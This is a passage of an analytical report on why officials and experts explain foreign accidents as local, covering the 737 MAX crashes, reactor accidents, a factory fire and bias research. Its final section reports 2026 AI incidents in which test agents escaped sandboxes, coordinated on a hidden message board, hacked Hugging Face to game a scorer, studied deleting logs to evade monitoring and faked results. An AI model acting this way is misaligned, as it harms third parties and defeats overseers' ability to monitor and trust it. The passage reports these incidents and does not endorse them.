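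Boeing's public statements that November drew attention to Lion Air's maintenance and pilots. Mechanics had failed to fix a fault from earlier flights, and another crew had overcome the same problem the day before by switching off the motor that moved the tail. The explanation was plausible because Lion Air had a poor reputation and the European Union had banned the airline from its airspace until 2016. But Indonesian investigators later found that a workshop in Florida had supplied the faulty sensor with the wrong calibration. In their final October 2019 report, they listed nine contributing factors, including the design and approval of MCAS, the airline's maintenance and the crew's actions.

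The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, thought the danger extended beyond Indonesia. Nine days after the crash it ordered airlines to tell pilots how to respond to a false sensor reading. In December 2018 its staff estimated that, without a correction, the fault could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The FAA still let the aircraft fly while Boeing rewrote the software. In Downer's terms this was a redemption defence, but the regulator offered it before the fault was fixed.

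On 10 March 2019 a second 737 MAX crashed, six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, and killed 157 people. Ethiopian Airlines had a much better reputation than Lion Air, and the captain had more than 8,000 hours of experience. The crew switched off the tail motor, as Boeing and the FAA had advised, but the aircraft was flying too fast for them to move the tail by hand.

China grounded the aircraft on 11 March, the day after the crash. Its aviation authority noted that both jets were almost new and had crashed soon after take-off. Indonesia followed the same day, and Singapore, Australia, Britain and the European Union on 12 March. That evening the acting head of the FAA said its review had found no basis for grounding the aircraft. Canada grounded it on the morning of 13 March, and the United States did so that afternoon, citing satellite data and evidence from the crash site that linked the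 two accidents.

China may have had other motives. It was in a trade dispute with the United States and was developing an airliner to compete with the 737. Its airlines did not resume passenger flights with the MAX until January 2023, more than two years after the FAA cleared it. But Chinese airlines had nearly 100 of the aircraft, more than any other country's, so grounding them was expensive. Canada and Britain, which were not in a comparable dispute with Washington, reached the same conclusion within two days.

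The second 737 MAX crash was much stronger evidence than the first. Suppose that modern airliners have one fatal crash per five million flights. The 737 MAX had made about 500,000 flights, so the expected number of crashes was 0.1. If crashes follow a Poisson distribution, the chance of at least one was about one in ten, so a single crash could plausibly have been bad luck. The chance of at least two was about one in 200. Regulators could therefore suspect a common cause without knowing exactly what had happened in Ethiopia.

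Downer argues that aviation engineers make aircraft so reliable largely by keeping designs stable and learning from how they perform in service. An airline therefore has good reason to treat a crash abroad as evidence about its own jets. The 737 MAX was an old design with a new piece of software, so its predecessors' good record gave less assurance than it seemed to.

Some Americans still blamed the pilots. Sam Graves, a Republican congressman, said at a hearing in May 2019 that pilots trained in the United States would have coped with the emergency. In late 2022 the US National Transportation Safety Board complained that Ethiopia's final report did not cover the crew's performance adequately. The board may have been right about the crew, who left the engines at take-off power. But Boeing sold the 737 MAX all over the world, so the plane had to be safe with the pilots that airlines employed.

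### What made the difference?

In all four cases, people could see that their own country had something in common with the place where the accident happened. The N Reactor at Hanford also used graphite and pressure tubes, Germany also had a high standard of engineering, the plant at Institute had the same owner, and the 737 MAX was the same aircraft at home and abroad. But the cause of the accident was not always shared. The N Reactor lacked the RBMK's most dangerous property, and the Institute leak involved a different chemical. A visible resemblance can therefore lead people to reject a claim of difference that is largely correct.

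Someone also had to be able to act on the resemblance without the consent of those who had offered the local explanation. Foreign regulators could ground an American aircraft, German voters could remove a state government, and Congress could pass a disclosure law over the objections of chemical companies. The N Reactor is a partial exception because the department that had defended it also closed it, though it did so after outside reviewers had criticised the reactor and the military need had gone. The closure did not require a change in American public opinion, which hardly moved after Chernobyl.

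Comparisons of more countries also suggest that organised opponents matter. Bernardi, Morales and colleagues (2018) studied 12 democracies over the two years after the accident in *The effects of the Fukushima disaster on nuclear energy debates and policies*. They suggest that governments are more likely to change policy when protesters have public support and major political allies, and that protest is more likely where opponents can build on an existing dispute and existing organisations. Germany fits this description well, but they present these ideas as hypotheses for future research.

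Opponents may also have commercial reasons to prefer a general explanation. *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power* (Makarin, Qian and Wang, 2024), a preliminary paper, found that growth in the number of nuclear plants slowed worldwide after Chernobyl, and that democracies accounted for most of the slowdown. In the United States, fossil-fuel companies gave more money to congressional candidates after the accident, and their donations became associated with votes against nuclear power. In Britain, members of parliament sponsored by miners' unions became much more likely to speak against nuclear energy, but no more likely to speak about other dangers to the public. An earlier version, *The Political Economic Effect of Chernobyl on Nuclear Energy Investment* (Qian, 2023), found a greater slowdown in democracies with large fossil-fuel reserves.

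Chernobyl probably does not explain the whole slowdown. According to Hoffman and Durlak's figures, construction starts peaked at 35 to 40 reactors a year between 1968 and 1978, then fell steeply. American electricity companies had ordered no new reactors since 1978. The accident may have prolonged a decline that high costs and Three Mile Island had already helped to cause. The study of donations and speeches is better evidence of Chernobyl's effect, because it compares the same politicians before and after the accident.

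Four cases cannot establish any of these conditions, especially since all four were chosen because the local explanation failed. A fair test would also include accidents where people at home had the same reasons for doubt but were still reassured, and these are easy to find. Fort St. Vrain kept its graphite core, and France kept its reactors after an accident in a peer country. Japan left its severe-accident measures voluntary even after the deaths at Tokaimura. After Fukushima, the NRC let American plants with the same model of reactor keep running.

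## Why do people and institutions reach for local explanations?

British, American, Japanese and Soviet officials all gave local explanations of foreign accidents, sometimes before they knew what had happened. They may have been following ordinary habits of judgement, trying to make a rival look bad, or reading ambiguous evidence to suit themselves. All three can shape the same speech, but they imply different reactions to an ally's accident and a rival's.

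### A fire in another factory

The American safety researchers Richard Cook and David Woods named this habit "distancing through differencing" in a chapter of that title about a factory fire. They wanted to understand why even very good organisations fail to learn from accidents. *Behind Human Error* (Woods, Dekker and colleagues, 2010) tells the story in full.

A chemical caught fire while workers were maintaining a machine in the clean room of a large American factory. Automatic systems shut off the chemicals and put the fire out. Nobody was hurt, but the fire may have cost the company more than a million dollars. Investigators searched the company's files and found that a very similar fire had broken out earlier that year at one of its factories abroad.

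People at the American factory heard about the foreign fire informally straight away, although the formal report was slow to circulate. The safety staff noted that the other factory was outside the United States, used a slightly different model of the same machine and had different systems for containing fires. They decided such a fire "couldn't happen here" and did not review their own hazards. The operators thought the foreign workers were less skilled, motivated and careful than Americans.

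After the fire at home, workers on another shift said much the same about the Americans who had been on duty. Woods and colleagues found no evidence that workers differed in this way between shifts or countries, and one of the workers involved in the fire was among the more skilled.

Some of the differences the safety staff noticed were real, but they had little to do with how a fire starts. A better system for containing fires only helps once something is burning. The American factory had weaknesses that a review might have found. The chemical lines were labeled outside the machine but not inside, where maintenance took place. The rules required a second worker to watch for mistakes, but during some steps that worker had to read instructions from a screen or stand on the far side of the machine.

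This is a single case, and Cook and Woods already knew that the first warning had been relevant, because the company hired them as consultants after the second fire. The safety staff had presumably also dismissed reports that were irrelevant. We therefore cannot infer from the case how often people make this mistake. But it shows that they can make it without hostility between countries or an industry to defend, since both factories belonged to the same company, which had an excellent safety record.

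### Asking why it happened there

People may favour local explanations partly because of the comparison they make when they ask why something happened. According to one psychological theory that Woods and colleagues describe, we explain an event by comparing it with a case in which it did not happen. If a dropped cigarette starts a fire, we blame the cigarette and take the oxygen for granted. But we blame the oxygen if a fire breaks out in a laboratory that was supposed to contain none.

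People can reach a local explanation by reasoning soundly from a badly chosen question. After Fukushima, people in France or America naturally asked why reactors had melted down in Japan and not at home. Only a difference between the countries can answer that question. The answer leaves out anything they had in common, such as weak rules about long blackouts, however much it contributed, just as an explanation of a fire usually leaves out oxygen. Somebody who asked instead what Fukushima had in common with the 1999 flood at the Blayais nuclear plant in France would notice the shared causes.

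A local explanation is also less painful. Woods and colleagues borrow a story from the Israeli researcher Zvi Lanir about the lexicographer Noah Webster, who supposedly came home early and found his wife in the arms of a servant. She said that he had surprised her, and he replied that she had astonished him. She had only misjudged when he would be home, but he had been wrong about his marriage. Webster could have spared himself the pain of admitting this by deciding that the servant had attacked her. Lanir thought that organisations often do something similar and treat an event as a local mishap when it contradicts their whole view of themselves.

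European safety specialists have met the same attitude in many industries. ESReDA's *Barriers to learning from incidents and accidents* (2015) lists "that couldn't happen to us; we operate differently" among the reasons companies fail to learn from one another. It advises managers to worry when people often say this without an explanation. This is a sensible test because it allows for justified claims of difference. ESReDA also accepts that many lessons depend on local circumstances.

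### Blaming a group's character

The operators' low opinion of foreign workers resembles what the psychologist Thomas Pettigrew called the "ultimate attribution error" in 1979. He proposed that prejudiced people blame bad behaviour by members of another group on their character, but excuse the same behaviour in their own group by pointing to circumstances.

Donald Taylor and Vaishna Jaggi had found this pattern in a small experiment in southern India, published in 1974. They asked 30 Hindu office clerks to explain good and bad behaviour by imaginary Hindus and Muslims. The clerks mostly attributed good behaviour by Hindus to character and bad behaviour to circumstances, and did the reverse for Muslims. In a study reported in 1976, Birt Duncan showed white American students a video of an argument that ended in an ambiguous shove. When a black man shoved a white man, 75 per cent called it violent,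 compared with 17 per cent when a white man shoved a black man. The students also attributed the shove more to personality when a black man did the shoving.

Later results were less consistent. In 1980 Andrew Sagar and Janet Schofield found that black schoolboys, like white ones, judged ambiguous acts more threatening when a black boy did them. This looks more like a shared stereotype than loyalty to one's own group. Miles Hewstone and Colleen Ward found in 1985 that Malay students in Malaysia and Singapore favoured their own group in their explanations, but Chinese students did not. Hewstone reviewed 19 studies in 1990 and found some support for Pettigrew's idea but no uniform bias.

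Bertram Malle's 2006 meta-analysis casts doubt on a related and better-known claim, that people explain their own behaviour by circumstances and other people's by character. Across 173 studies, the average difference was between −0.016 and 0.095 standard deviations, depending on how he measured it, and psychologists usually call even 0.2 small. But the expected bias did appear when people explained bad events, which are the kind this report covers.

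People's tendency to take credit for success and blame failure on something else is much stronger. In a 2004 analysis of 266 studies, Amy Mezulis and colleagues found an effect of 0.96 standard deviations overall, 1.05 in American samples and only 0.30 in Asian ones.

These experiments mostly tested students and office workers, who judged individuals in short scenarios, whereas nuclear engineers have drawings, inspection reports and years of training. The research may help to explain why people so readily believed that Soviet operators were reckless or that Japanese ones were too obedient. It cannot explain why an engineer would say that the RBMK had a dangerous void coefficient, which was a true claim about a machine.

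### Two airliners

Rivalry between countries could give people a further reason to blame foreigners. On 1 September 1983, a Soviet fighter shot down Korean Air Lines Flight 007, which had strayed into Soviet airspace, killing all 269 people on board. On 3 July 1988, an American warship, the USS Vincennes, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing 290.

The American political scientist Robert Entman compared how Time, Newsweek, CBS Evening News, The New York Times and The Washington Post covered the two events, first in 1991 and again in *Projections of Power* (Entman, 2003). He found that these American outlets presented the Soviet attack on the Korean airliner as a moral outrage and the American attack on the Iranian one as a technical problem. Newsweek's cover called the Soviet attack murder. The outlets also paid more attention to the Korean airliner's victims and to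 the people who had killed them. In the two weeks after each event, The New York Times ran nearly three times as many stories about the Korean airliner as about the Iranian one, and The Washington Post about twice as many.

The two events differed, so unequal coverage alone is not evidence of bias. President Reagan told reporters in 1988, in remarks broadcast on The MacNeil/Lehrer NewsHour, that there was "no comparison" between them. He said the American crew had fired at a distant shape on a radar screen, whereas Soviet pilots had identified the Korean aircraft "for what it was" before shooting it down. He had a point about the Vincennes, which was also fighting Iranian gunboats at the time.

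Reagan's claims about the Soviets were less well supported. The Week's *Here's the last time Russia shot down a passenger plane* says that American intelligence knew almost immediately that the attack was a mistake. The International Civil Aviation Organization concluded in 1993 that Soviet commanders had assumed the airliner was an American spy plane without doing enough to identify it. An opinion article in Common Dreams (2014) accused the Reagan administration of suppressing evidence in the Soviets' favour from intercepted communications.

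American statements about the Vincennes were also misleading. According to The Nation's *How the US Media Demonizes Iran*, the US government at first denied responsibility, then said that the ship had been in international waters and that the airliner had been descending towards it. It later admitted that the last two claims were false.

The Soviets were no fairer. Time's *Turning on the Heat* reported that they at first claimed innocence, then said the Korean airliner was spying for the United States. In 1988 Soviet television news reported the American attack but left out Reagan's statement that it was an error, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet TV Reports Attack on Jet*.

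Journalists in allied countries could be just as partisan. RRJ's *Shots in the Dark*, an article in a Canadian journalism magazine, reviewed four weeks of coverage of the Korean airliner's downing in three Toronto newspapers and judged it generally biased and emotional. Canada had no conduct of its own to excuse, so the journalists may have been taking the Western side in the Cold War, or they may simply have been horrified.

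Entman's comparison is a good parallel for how people assign blame, but a poor one for how they analyse accidents. The fighter pilot and the ship's captain both fired on purpose, so it made sense to ask whether they were guilty, whereas nobody at Chernobyl or Fukushima meant to destroy a reactor. After a reactor accident, foreigners also have to decide whether their own reactors share the cause. Few of the journalists covering the airliners faced a similar question, since an American could call the Soviet attack murder without drawing any conclusion about American radar. Entman also compared a rival's action with his own country's, which leaves open whether American journalists would have treated an ally as gently as they treated the US Navy.

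### Sincere experts and ambiguous evidence

Governments and companies also have interests to protect, and sometimes they lie. Tobacco companies publicly disputed the link between smoking and lung cancer long after accepting it privately. Downer thinks some advocates of nuclear power have behaved like this to some degree, but that deceit cannot explain most of what nuclear experts say. He argues that anyone who spends time with these experts finds them as earnest and well-intentioned as their critics.

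Downer argues instead that honest people can produce misleading conclusions when the evidence allows several readings. An estimate of a reactor's safety combines many smaller judgements, such as how high a flood might rise or how often a pump fails. The specialist who makes each judgement knows how uncertain it is. But specialists in other fields need a number for their own calculations, so the doubts tend to disappear as the figure passes from one group to the next. The official who finally quotes the result may not know how uncertain it is, and may therefore speak more confidently than the specialists would have.

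The causes of an accident are similarly ambiguous. Fukushima involved an enormous wave, a careless company, a weak regulator and an old reactor, but also blackout rules that were too weak in many countries. An expert can emphasise the first four without saying anything false. Downer argues that experts usually choose among defensible interpretations in ways that reflect their own interests, often without noticing, and that institutions listen to some experts more than others.

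We can distinguish this from deception by comparing what people say in public with what they say in private. The tobacco companies' public statements did not match their private ones. The British official who wrote the emails about Fukushima was just as optimistic in private, which suggests sincerity. The American regulator's record is mixed, because its staff expressed more worry about flooding in their private notes than in their public answers.

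In another American example from Downer, NRC officials said their analyses during the Fukushima accident showed no danger to Tokyo, about 150 miles from the plant. An unnamed source told Downer that the commission's software could not model anything more than 50 miles away. If so, the statement was literally true but was not evidence that Tokyo was safe. Downer calls this an elision, even if the officials believed for other reasons that the city was safe.

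The nuclear industry has a large interest in explaining accidents away, but Downer overstates it. American electricity companies had to maintain a shared insurance pool of about $12 billion, while Japan had set aside roughly $80 billion for the Fukushima clean-up alone by late 2013. Downer concludes that nobody could make an economic case for nuclear power while admitting that such accidents are possible. But three accidents in 15,000 reactor-years implies a rate of one in 5,000. If each accident cost $80 billion, the expected cost would be $16 million per reactor per year, which adds about 0.2 cents per kilowatt-hour for a large reactor generating about 8 billion kilowatt-hours a year. Even the $500 billion estimate that Downer cites would add only about 1.25 cents, which would hurt the industry but not obviously ruin it. A company still has good reason to avoid the subject, because a single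 accident could bankrupt it and frighten voters into closing its other reactors.

Downer's explanation is hard to refute because a sincere expert may use the same words as a careful liar. It also applies to critics of nuclear power, who have their own reasons to prefer to see an accident as evidence that every reactor is dangerous.

### Organisations that learned from others

Several studies have found that organisations learn from other organisations' failures, so people do not always dismiss such failures. *Failing to Learn?* (Madsen and Desai, 2010) used the record of orbital rocket launches around the world from 1957 to 2004 to study how experience affected the chance that the next launch would fail. Launch organisations learned more from failures than from successes, and benefited from other organisations' failures as well as their own. Much of this happened during the Cold War, but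 the result is an average over all launch organisations, so it does not show whether Americans learned as much from Soviet failures as from one another's.

Joel Baum and Kristina Dahlin (2007) studied accidents at large American freight railways between 1975 and 2001. When a railway's accident record was close to its target, it relied mostly on its own experience. When the record was far from the target, the railway learned more from accidents at other railways, which suggests that managers could learn from other companies but did not always try to.

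Diwas KC, Bradley Staats and Francesca Gino (2013) followed 71 heart surgeons through more than 6,500 operations with a new technology over ten years. The surgeons learned more from their colleagues' failures than from their colleagues' successes, but more from their own successes than their own failures. The researchers suggested that surgeons tend to blame their own failures on bad luck or other outside causes, which protects their self-esteem but prevents them from learning. This suggests that people can find it easier to learn from somebody else's mistake because it does not threaten them. A foreign accident threatens engineers only when their own machine might have the same fault.

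The surgeons and the railways could study many failures of similar equipment and soon see whether a change had worked. Nuclear regulators lack these advantages because severe reactor accidents are rare, and the three best-known ones involved very different reactors or very different causes.

Nuclear plants have nevertheless become much better at noticing smaller problems. Carroll, Rudolph and Hatakenaka (2002), in *Learning From Organizational Experience*, reported that a typical plant recorded more than 2,000 problems a year, 90 per cent of which it would once have ignored. They also saw apparent long-term effects of Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Bhopal on how nuclear and chemical plants learned. But even the best plants struggled to look beyond broken equipment, human error and poor procedures to the deeper causes.

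Before the Three Mile Island accident, American plants had missed the warning from Davis-Besse and also one from abroad, a similar incident in 1974 at Beznau in Switzerland (listed by ESReDA). Herman Dieckamp, the president of the company that owned Three Mile Island, said afterwards that the industry's poor system for sharing experience had helped to make his plant vulnerable. *Learning from organizational incidents* (Huber, 2009) describes a similar problem within a single chemical company, whose separate units learned from their own incidents but did not pass on the lessons. In cases like these, nobody needs to explain away an accident, because the people who could learn from it may never hear of it.

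### Allies and rivals

These explanations predict different reactions depending on where the accident happens.

| Explanation | If the country is an ally | If the country is a rival |
|---|---|---|
| Looking for differences | People find differences and dismiss the accident | They do the same |
| Blaming a group's character | They blame circumstances more, especially if they see the ally as similar to themselves | They blame carelessness or dishonesty |
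| Rivalry | They are sympathetic and call it a tragedy or a technical fault | They call it a disgrace and blame the political system |
| Interests and ambiguity | They disown it if they use the same technology and have a lot to lose | They do the same |

Governments don't have to be rivals to explain away each other's accidents. British and American officials explained away Fukushima almost as quickly as Chernobyl, although Japan was an ally. Rivalry may have affected which explanation they chose. In the first days after Fukushima they mostly blamed the tsunami and the age of the plant, whereas by late 1986 British ministers and peers were accusing Soviet operators of deliberately breaking the rules. But the Soviet delegation had also blamed the operators, so British speakers could have repeated the accusation without being hostile.

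Lord Marshall saw technical lessons for the West in an American accident but not in a Soviet one. Rivalry could explain the difference, but he also had a sound technical reason, because only the American reactor resembled the one he wanted to build. Soviet officials mocked American capitalism after Three Mile Island but still applied the accident's lesson about containment to their own pressurised-water reactors, so rivalry influenced what they told the public more than what they built.

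The 737 MAX allows a cleaner comparison because regulators in many countries were judging the same aircraft. If rivalry had determined their decisions, America's allies would have waited for the FAA, but several grounded the aircraft before it did. The FAA, the regulator in the country that built the aircraft, waited longest, as we would expect if interests explained the decisions.

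## How have AI incidents been explained across borders so far?

The United States and China lead the world in developing AI, and each increasingly objects to the other's AI policies. If rivalry decides how people explain accidents, we would expect Chinese commentators to blame American AI failures on America, and American commentators to blame Chinese failures on China. Both had the opportunity to do so in 2026.

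The main case began at OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT. In July 2026 its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a New York company that hosts AI models and data for download. An AI agent is a model that carries out tasks on computers with little human direction.

### What happened at Hugging Face

OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could attack software. It gave the agents hundreds of hacking problems and ran them in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers meant to contain their actions. To measure the models' full ability, it left out some of the safeguards in its public products. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents reached the internet and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and of Hugging Face's, where they obtained a limited amount of private data. No human had told them to attack either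 company.

The agents were trying to cheat on the test. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 problems, and the agents rarely gave up on a problem even when it looked impossible. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the problems the agents discussed with one another during the incident, about four times their share of the test. OpenAI had meant the agents to work separately, but they shared their discoveries on an improvised message board. Some refused to join in, and one described the hacking as "clearly unethical".

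Two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, sent three investigators to OpenAI for a total of six days and published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Greenblatt (2026), one of the three, wrote in a summary that about 1,200 agents used the board between 7 and 13 July and about 700 joined the attack. In their written reasoning, the agents most often gave their aim as learning how the test's scoring program worked so that they could trick it. Most already had the answers but expected the program to reject answers obtained by cheating. OpenAI's version of the program did not check for cheating, so breaking into Hugging Face did not improve their scores.

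OpenAI had missed earlier signs. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using a message board, but the managers who handled a related security problem in early July did not know what the board meant. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI connected the break-in to its own agents on 20 July and said so publicly the next day.

In that first statement, OpenAI (2026) stressed that the models had been running with reduced safeguards. A week later it added that no model planned for upcoming release had been involved in the attack on Hugging Face. This was a rather narrow relevance defence of its products, since GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had already released, accounted for roughly 5 per cent of the activity, according to Greenblatt.

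The safeguards did make a difference, as OpenAI later found that its models were more than 100 times less likely to compromise computer systems in the same test when run with the instructions and software used in ChatGPT. But the behaviour was not limited to that cybersecurity test, since agents had also left each other messages and reached the internet during training in May and June.

By August OpenAI had broadened its explanation, calling the incident a "warning shot" for itself and for the world and saying that many other companies' models would soon be as capable. It was telling its competitors almost the opposite of what the Soviet delegate Valery Legasov said in 1986, when he ruled out a Chernobyl in foreign reactors. OpenAI had an interest in saying this, because the incident would reflect less badly on it if every developer would soon face the same danger. But it also admitted its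 own failures, and said that monitoring it already used elsewhere would have raised the alarm more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems.

Nobody outside OpenAI has established how much of the fault was specific to the company. To find out, an investigator would have to compare its security with that of other laboratories. METR and Redwood had agreed with OpenAI to study only how the agents behaved, not whether the safeguards worked.

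### How Chinese newspapers explained it

Chinese newspapers were especially interested in what Hugging Face did after the attack. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its staff first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but the models' safeguards could not distinguish investigators from attackers and blocked the requests. The staff then used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model made by the Chinese company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu AI. Anyone can download an open-weight model's trained parameters and run it, so Hugging Face could use GLM-5.2 on its own computers and keep the stolen passwords and other evidence in-house.

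On 22 July, the day after OpenAI's admission, the state newspaper Global Times published a Chinese-language commentary, *前所未有的人工智能失控事故！中方救场* ("Unprecedented AI loss-of-control accident! China to the rescue"). The writer said Americans had been horrified when something like the film *The Terminator* happened in their own country, and even more surprised that a Chinese AI had saved them. He added that an OpenAI executive had recently warned that China's open models would cause a loss of control, and he considered the incident an answer to that warning.

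The next day, the newspaper's English edition carried a longer article, *Chinese open-source model helps US system rein in rogue agent* (Chen, Tao and Chen, 2026). It quoted Chen Jing, of the Technology and Strategy Research Institute, who said the incident had exposed "structural flaws" in America's closed approach to AI. He pointed out that filters meant to prevent misuse could also shut out the people defending a system.

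Chen Jing's local explanation covers only the clean-up. He was right about why American models would not help Hugging Face, but they refused after the break-in, so their refusal cannot have caused it. Those models had too many safeguards to help with the clean-up, whereas the agents that attacked had unusually few. Anyone who blames the closed approach for the break-in has to explain how secrecy let the agents out. Outsiders might have understood the message board in May if OpenAI had told them about it, but this is speculation.

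People outside China have also given this explanation. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, said in OpenAI's first statement that no single company "working in secret" would solve AI safety, and that every defender needed broad access to AI. His company hosts open models, so he had a commercial reason to say this, as Z.ai would. But he was contrasting open companies with closed ones, and both groups include American companies. Global Times equated "closed" with "American", although its article reported that almost 200 Silicon Valley companies were defending Chinese open-weight models.

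Chinese journalists also exaggerated the rescue. EconoTimes' *Chinese Reports Link Hugging Face Breach to AI-Agent Security Risks* (2026) compared their accounts with Hugging Face's timeline. Hugging Face's security staff had cut off the intruder before they used GLM-5.2 to work out what had happened from about 17,600 recorded actions, but Xinhua, the state news agency, had presented the model as helping to resolve the crisis. Journalists elsewhere made the same mistake. *Use of Chinese AI to stop rogue OpenAI agent sparks concerns* (2026), a news story reposted by ChinaTechNews, said that Hugging Face had used the Chinese model "to rein in a rogue agent", and Global Times took this wording from Reuters.

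On 27 July the Chinese portal china.com ran an article headlined *美国发生AI失控事故 OpenAI自家AI入侵Hugging Face* ("AI loss-of-control accident in the US: OpenAI's own AI breaks into Hugging Face"). It said the incident had raised doubts about the safety mechanisms of American technology companies. This comes closer to a local explanation, because it places the fault with American companies. The doubts were reasonable, since OpenAI had been late to notice the break-in, but the article did not compare these companies with Chinese ones.

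Other Chinese writers gave general explanations. In *AI智能体入侵“抱抱脸”事件调查报告提示* (2026), published in the official newspaper Science and Technology Daily on 29 August, Zhang Jiaxin described the investigations and said the industry would have to redesign its defences. Developers had mostly tried to contain one model at a time, by isolating it and watching for odd behaviour, but the incident showed that several agents could set up their own channels and divide the work between them. Zhang listed OpenAI's delays in detail but drew a lesson for all AI developers, and did not mention the Chinese model.

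Zhang made the agents sound slightly more sinister than the investigators did. She wrote that they had studied how to falsify and delete records of their actions to escape monitoring. They did study this, but Greenblatt reported that they mostly wanted to hide their cheating from the scoring program and only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people.

A month earlier the same newspaper had published a short video, *OpenAI智能体侵入Hugging Face，AI真的会“造反”吗？* (2026), which asked whether AI might really "rebel" and what ordinary users should look out for. Both questions concern AI in general, including the AI its Chinese viewers use. Despite its version of the rescue, Xinhua also quoted Zhang Yue, a professor at Shandong University, who asked whether people could fully understand, verify and supervise increasingly autonomous systems.

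Chinese commentators often combined criticism of the United States with a call for cooperation. Liu Dian, a researcher at Fudan University, told Global Times that China and the United States should work together to monitor risks and respond to security problems. In *How a Chinese model stopped a cyberattack when US guard rails failed*, an opinion article for Hong Kong's South China Morning Post, Wei (2026) mocked Washington for treating Chinese models as a threat but concluded that countries had to manage the dangers together. A call for cooperation implies that the danger is shared. It also suited China, because cooperation would make it harder to justify the restrictions on Chinese models that American officials were considering.

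The Global Times article quoted one Chinese official, foreign ministry spokesman Lin Jian, who said that China opposed turning technology into a political issue. But he was responding to an American accusation against a different Chinese company, not to the break-in.

### How Americans explained it

American journalists and executives concentrated on OpenAI's conduct and the growing ability of AI models. Fortune (2026) reported that AI executives wanted OpenAI to release more details, and that its president, Greg Brockman, had avoided journalists' questions while the company investigated. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* predicted questions about liability and disclosure. These concerns were about a company rather than a country.

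Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) instead emphasised that models were getting better at complex attacks, particularly without their safeguards. One of the METR and Redwood investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the incident "a major warning shot" that might be the last. Both explanations are general, though Axios' leaves developers a way to reduce the danger.

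Some Americans also saw the episode as a problem of competition with China. According to the story reposted by ChinaTechNews, they feared that strict safeguards on American models would drive security teams to Chinese rivals. Anthropic, another American developer, was diverting cybersecurity questions from its advanced Claude Fable 5 model to an older one, and OpenAI was also blocking such work. Both had reason to be careful, because attackers had tricked models into helping them by posing as defenders. OpenAI responded by admitting Hugging Face to a programme that gives approved defenders fuller access.

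This worry was about who would benefit from the incident rather than what had caused it. It could also support opposite policies, since someone who feared dependence on Chinese models could call for either restrictions on them or looser safeguards on American ones.

Washington was already debating restrictions on Chinese models for other reasons. Chen and colleagues cite a Politico report that the government was considering a ban soon after the Chinese company Moonshot AI released a powerful model, Kimi K3. The technology companies opposing a ban argued that it would hurt American start-ups without stopping the models from spreading. The break-in was awkward for supporters of a ban, because the dangerous agents were American and an American victim had found a Chinese model useful.

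### Incidents at other companies

Other American developers soon had incidents to report too. Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), the company explained that the models' instructions described a simulation, but a mistake in the set-up had connected the models to the internet. It still judged that the models had behaved badly, because they had discounted evidence that the systems were real. CNN reported in August that Meta's model had also hacked a company during a test, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's had entered three companies' systems.

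After these disclosures it was harder to blame the Hugging Face attack on OpenAI alone. But the incidents did not all have the same cause. OpenAI's agents got past barriers meant to keep them off the internet, whereas Anthropic's models had an internet connection they should not have had. A machine-written summary in the OECD's AI incident database, *AI Models Escape Sandboxes, Launch Cyberattacks and Breach Security* (2026), obscured this difference by describing models from several companies as having all escaped controlled environments. In both OpenAI's and Anthropic's cases, models pursued a task recklessly once they could reach other people's computers.

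METR had by then documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, left test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR wanted outside experts to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, with enough access to run the models and study their training data. This access would help separate local causes from general ones. Without it, outsiders have to rely largely on each company's account of why the incidents happened.

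A critic in Beijing could still have called all this an American problem, since OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google are American companies. That became harder to argue in August because of a Chinese model.

### Kimi K3 and Washington

Frontier Security, an American research company, tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 on a hacking problem. Instead of solving it, the model escaped the sandbox, downloaded the answers from a public website and read the solution. The escape was not very clever, according to The Next Web's *China's Kimi K3 broke out of its test sandbox* (2026), and the model did not hack anybody.

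Some reports made the test sound more official than it was. The Reuters article *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (Straits Times, 2026) said that Kimi K3 had bypassed a sandbox of the British government's AI Security Institute. Insurance Journal (2026) explained that Frontier had run the test independently, using the institute's freely available software.

Yaron Singer of Frontier said that Kimi K3, which anyone can download, lacked the necessary guardrails. This claim concerns one model, and other researchers can test it. But OpenAI's agents had also been running with reduced safeguards and looking for a way to cheat. OpenAI had reduced the safeguards for an internal test, whereas the public could obtain Kimi K3 as it was. However, OpenAI's agents did far more damage.

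The American government had criticised Moonshot on different grounds two weeks before the test became public. On 22 July it accused the company of secretly copying an Anthropic model through distillation (training one model on another's answers) and of using Nvidia chips in breach of American export controls, according to the OECD's *US Accuses China's Moonshot AI of Stealing Anthropic Model* (2026). China called such accusations of theft groundless.

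The accusation that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on an American model's answers would make it harder to dismiss Kimi K3 as a peculiarly Chinese danger. If the accusation is true, the two models may behave alike in some ways, and American developers should be more interested in what Kimi K3 does wrong. An official who calls Kimi K3 both a copy of American technology and dangerous in a way that American models are not would have to identify what Moonshot changed.

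American officials' complaints were about theft and security, so they are weak evidence of how Washington explains an accident. Kimi K3 had hurt nobody, and China had had no incident like the break-in at Hugging Face for the American government to explain. The Chinese reaction to the break-in is better evidence, but the attacker and the main victim were both American companies. Hugging Face's chief executive said he believed there had been "no malicious intent" and thanked OpenAI for its help.

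None of the incidents was a disaster with many victims. After Chernobyl, governments abroad had to tell frightened citizens whether their own reactors were safe. In the summer of 2026, no government had to explain why an AI had killed people or decide whether to shut down a system its economy relied on. A Chinese journalist or an American executive risked little by admitting that all AI agents might be dangerous. We therefore cannot infer from these cases that either country would be as willing to accept that explanation after a catastrophe.

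### Two Chinese replies in September

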